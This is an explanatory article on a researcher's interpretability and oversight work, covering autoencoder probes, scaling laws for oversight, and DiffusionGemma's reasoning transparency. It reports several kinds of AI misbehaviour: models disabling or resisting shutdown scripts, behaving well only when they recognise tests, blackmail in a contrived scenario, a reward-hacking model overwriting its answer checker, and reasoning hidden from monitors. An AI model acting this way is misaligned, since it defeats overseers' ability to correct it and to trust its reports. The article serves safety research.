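A commenter on *Takeaways* argued that even a perfect autoencoder might do worse than ordinary probes in this comparison. The researchers used the same layer for every task, and a model may represent a concept clearly only at some other layer. A complex concept may also consist of many simple features, and an autoencoder probe can use only a few latents, whereas an ordinary probe can combine any number of weak signals. Another commenter accepted that the results matter little to someone who wants autoencoders only for discovery, but still considered the results bad news, because latents are less useful in practice if they reflect a model's own concepts and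 not the ones people care about.

The paper gives this defense some support. Kantamneni and Engels said autoencoders had made it considerably easier to find the faults in the datasets, since public tools already describe what many latents respond to. They also expected their conventional method to miss a misleading clue that was only the second or third most important. They suggested testing this advantage in speed and coverage with a benchmark that gives researchers little time. They described the paper as one carefully tested data point, not a case against autoencoders in general.

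Engels's master's thesis of May 2025, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, combines four of these projects into one argument. It starts with the circular features, as a success for autoencoders, and then presents the probing results, which Engels interprets as a sign that autoencoders may not capture a model's true concepts. The chapters on dark matter and low-rank adaptation follow as attempts to understand and reduce the method's failures. This is not the order in which the research happened, since he and his co-authors had posted the dark matter paper four months before the probing paper.

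Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions. They found that autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent, and became less enthusiastic about research on improving them. Goodfire, an interpretability company, replied in an article on using autoencoder probes to detect personal information that recent evaluations may underestimate autoencoders, because most used clean labels and test data much like the training data. This is a weak objection to the paper by Kantamneni and Engels, which Goodfire cites, because they tested noisy labels and test data that differed from the training data. There is a similar dispute over steering, which means changing a model's behavior by altering its activations. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford web page, mentions a paper whose title says that simple methods outperform autoencoders at steering,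 and a reply whose title says the opposite.

In 2026, some researchers were redesigning sparse autoencoders. Dooms and colleagues, for example, designed bilinear autoencoders to detect curved shapes instead of single directions. Such work may address the complaint that autoencoders describe activations badly. But researchers would still need tests like Kantamneni and Engels's to learn whether a better description lets anyone do what a simple probe cannot.

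### Rating overseers like chess players

In April 2025, Engels and Kantamneni turned to a different safety problem, scalable oversight, in which weaker overseers supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. Engels, David Baek and Kantamneni shared first authorship, and Tegmark was the fourth author.

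They borrowed chess's Elo system, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives their odds of winning. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about 9% of the time. They had language models play four games that pit an overseer against an opponent, and rated each model separately in the two roles. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking.

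They also modeled oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each have a 90% chance of success have a 73% chance overall. The table shows the estimated success rates with the best number of stages when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's task | Success |
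|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden adversary in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden flaws in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than it is, because a judge could be right half the time by flipping a coin. Oversight generally succeeds even less often as the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees widens.

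These figures come from games and don't measure the odds of controlling a real system. The models played roles assigned by their prompts, and the tasks were simpler than real ones. The researchers also measured only single stages and calculated the results for multiple stages by assuming that a failure at one stage had no effect on the next. They hoped that others would apply the same method to more realistic settings.

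## Research and mentoring at Google DeepMind

Engels's MIT thesis is dated May 2025. By December 1 he was at Google DeepMind, listed second of eight authors on an essay from its mechanistic interpretability team, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). He probably moved between those dates. According to MATS, Neel Nanda, the team's leader and Engels's former mentor, had been losing confidence in ambitious interpretability since mid-2024 and becoming more optimistic about practical uses.

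### A pragmatic turn

In the essay, the team gave up on trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Nanda, Engels and their colleagues instead wanted to start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then find a "proxy task" they could measure on today's models to track progress on that problem.

Their main example came from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to zero, but only because the model had learned to recognize tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, it recognized tests less often and misbehaved about 8% of the time. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed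 out that this simple subtraction had worked where years of ambitious research had not helped. The essay acknowledged that the subtracted vector might also contain concepts related to misbehavior, in which case the subtraction could have caused some of the misbehavior it seemed to reveal.

The essay also recommends trying the simplest method first. The team had investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The model was solving math problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that it would be shut down when it asked for the next problem. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Once they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations. This explanation may not cover every model,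 since Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

Researchers can still follow their curiosity under this approach, but only for a limited time. The team tries to learn within about two weeks whether an idea is working. By then, the researchers should be able to show that their insight helps with a task or correctly predicts the result of a new experiment.

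### The case for deeper understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao compared pragmatic methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. The fix may fail later, and nobody will know why. Future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, so Gao wanted knowledge that would still apply to them. Deep understanding could also answer questions that observing behavior cannot, such as whether a well-behaved model is scheming.

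Gao also argued that researchers doing ambitious work can measure their progress. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behavior of a small model. Gao's team could explain behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team was explaining new models it had trained to be easy to interpret, which is easier than explaining existing ones.

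One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. The reader added that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model, and saw little difference between pragmatic interpretability and an ambitious approach that settled for partial understanding. Another reader defended Gao, arguing that pragmatic methods are limited. If developers train a model to avoid setting off a detector, the model may learn to hide what the detector looks for, and researchers who don't understand the model may not notice.

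A critic of the pragmatic essay objected that the greatest discoveries rarely start with a practical use in mind, and that Newton could not have predicted the effects of his work on mechanics. Nanda, Engels and their colleagues conceded that this might be right. They wanted some researchers to keep pursuing basic science, though they disagreed among themselves about how many. But they thought curiosity already drew more researchers to basic science than its value justified, so an additional researcher should probably do something more practical. Neither side wanted the other to stop, so much of the dispute is about how to divide the field's effort.

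*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a compromise in which researchers train AI assistants to predict a model's behavior from its activations. The assistant must first compress the activations into a short list of readable concepts. Such an assistant might provide the complete understanding Gao wants while also answering practical questions.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift. Its long-term goal had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now favored work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Engels had spent part of 2026 on a model whose design made the problem of unwritten thinking seem especially serious.

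### Auditing a model that writes many words at once

Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and cannot change earlier ones. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can check this reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and some arguments that a model is safe to release rely on such checks.

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma fills a "canvas" of 256 tokens at once and revises the whole canvas repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) investigated whether this makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. Engels led the project and was the main discoverer of several of its results.

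The canvas starts as random tokens. At each step, the model estimates the probability of every possible token at every position, using the whole canvas, including later positions. It keeps the tokens it chose with high confidence and replaces the rest with new random tokens. It also passes a vector for each position to the next step. If it gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, this vector is 0.6 times the model's vector for "cat" plus 0.4 times its vector for "dog". The process usually takes 12 to 16 steps, and at most 48. For longer texts, the model adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts another.

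These vectors are the main worry because people cannot read them directly, so the model could use them to carry reasoning between steps without it appearing in the text. To measure how much hidden reasoning a design allows, Engels and his coauthors used "opaque serial depth", which Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) had introduced in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that never passes through something a person can read. Each written token interrupts the chain in an ordinary model, but in DiffusionGemma the chain can run through all 48 steps if the vectors are unreadable.

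| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, the comparable ordinary model | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the vectors count as readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they do not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last figure assumes all 48 steps. With 16 steps, it would be about a third as large, but still roughly ten times Gemma's. So whether DiffusionGemma allows much more hidden reasoning than Gemma depends mostly on whether people can read the vectors.

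To find out, the researchers removed most of the information in them. At each position, they kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% and spread the remaining probability evenly over the others. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so it did not need the discarded information for those tests. Keeping the eight most likely tokens also worked.

A short list of tokens helps a reader only if the tokens mean what they seem to mean. On 800 prompts from real chatbot users, the researchers compared the tokens above the 3% threshold with the finished text. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of them matched or were similar to a token that ended up at the same position or within ten positions of it. The vectors therefore seem to contain mostly guesses about the text. The test is generous, since a common word such as "the" will often appear within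 ten positions by chance, and the researchers accept that their argument is not conclusive.

Even if people can read every intermediate state of a model, they may not understand how it gets from one to the next. Engels and his coauthors call readable states variable transparency and an understandable process algorithmic transparency. A chess record, for example, shows every position in a game but not why the players made their moves.

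They asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before giving its reasoning. An ordinary model would have to write the number before any reasoning. At step 3, DiffusionGemma was split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, and 12 was the most likely two-digit answer. At step 4, it favored 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning further down the canvas, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and changed the answer to 8, which is correct if 400 itself doesn't count. The finished text looks as if the model answered correctly right away, and only the intermediate steps show that the reasoning came first. In other cases, the model settled on a wrong answer too early and never corrected it.

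Another example showed that the finished text can leave out part of the calculation. The researchers had the model continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3 and used it to work out the next numbers before replacing it with "Gold".

The researchers also ran published tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's responses. In some, they changed the prompt in a way that affected the model's behavior, then checked whether the monitor could detect the change in the model's reasoning. DiffusionGemma and Gemma scored about the same. But the responses usually filled several canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes in order, as an ordinary model writes tokens, so the tests could miss hidden reasoning within a single canvas. The researchers also warned that future models might use much larger canvases or learn to put information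 in their vectors that is harder to read.

Other researchers strengthened the result about the vectors in a follow-up study. Engels and his coauthors had found that keeping too few tokens made the model less accurate. The other researchers traced most of this loss to the way the program chose tokens, which could leave the model repeating one token endlessly. When they doubled the number of steps and used a more cautious rule for accepting tokens, keeping only the most likely token at each position was enough.

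The follow-up researchers also found rare cases where the model did use less likely tokens. In one, they asked for a letter and the letter three places after it, to which the model would normally answer G and J. Partway through, they raised the probability of H at the first position but kept G the most likely. One step later, the second answer changed from J to K, which is three places after H, so the model had used its second choice in the calculation. Even here, the vector held a readable mixture of letters, and the researchers found no calculation that people could not interpret.

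They also found that on easy problems, the answer often settled before the reasoning that supposedly led to it, while the reasoning usually settled first when the answer depended more on what was written there. People who monitor such a model may therefore need to check the order in which its text settled.

### Where Gemini's behavior comes from

Engels's team also studied Gemini, Google's main family of models. He had helped build linear probes that check Gemini's activations for signs of misuse. In 2026, the team published a series of informal updates on how training shapes Gemini's behavior.

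A language model first learns to predict text in pretraining, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it imitates example responses, often written by another model, and in reinforcement learning it receives rewards for good results. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) examines which stage gives Gemini its safety-relevant properties. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had gone through only pretraining, gave them the usual supervised fine-tuning and stopped there. They then compared these models with the ones Google had released.

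The two sets of models behaved very similarly on tests covering ethical dilemmas, dangerous requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, cheating on a programming task, and 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The result surprised the team, which concluded that supervised fine-tuning was a good place to intervene. The published comparison does not separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of pretraining, because it has no results for models with pretraining alone. One reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might simply be weak. The researchers did not claim that the finding applies to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

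Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) reports that deleting examples of a bad behavior from a model's training data is often surprisingly ineffective at removing that behavior. One of the behaviors was Gemini's tendency to doubt that the year was 2026. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model without this tendency, and trained Gemini 3 Flash on different responses to them. The confusion about dates largely disappeared when they used the original responses from Olmo's data, but persisted when they used responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

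They then looked at the 734 prompts for which either response mentioned a date.

| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Confused about dates afterward? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Yes |

Replacing the bad examples worked, but deleting them had almost no effect. Gemini's remaining responses were apparently enough to bring the behavior back. The researchers did not know whether those responses contained mild versions of the behavior that the filter missed, or whether the model had generalized from them to the kind of assistant that behaves this way.

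A similar pattern appeared with blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. The key examples involved role-play, and the researchers suspect that Gemini blackmails in this test largely because it tends to role-play. Blackmail was also easier to transmit. It increased when the researchers used Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts involving refusals, under 1% of the data.

### Supervising new researchers

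Engels now supervises MATS fellows himself, often together with Nanda. One project they advised was about reward hacking, which means earning a reward by cheating. In it, a small model rewarded for solving programming problems learned to overwrite the function that checked its answers.

Other fellows studied where Olmo's "values" come from. These are general considerations, such as playfulness or sensitivity about mental health, that influence a model's answers to subjective questions. A model can learn values that its developers never intended to teach. In a related project, a measure of models' values predicted their behavior in situations unrelated to safety, but inconsistently.

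Another project examined how a trait can pass from one model to another through training examples that look harmless. The first model writes the examples under a hidden instruction to give its answers the trait, and a second model trained on them can pick it up. Like the Gemini experiments, this suggests that developers cannot rely on inspecting examples one by one to predict what a model will learn from them.

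Engels currently works on post-training science and alignment stress testing, according to MATS. Stress testing means looking for ways in which a model's safety training, or the checks on it, could fail. Engels has proposed that MATS fellows measure how a model's character changes during post-training and look for surprising effects of training in open models. He has also suggested that they try to train a model to disguise its written reasoning. If that succeeds, the fellows can use the model to test monitoring methods, but he would also find a clear failure interesting.
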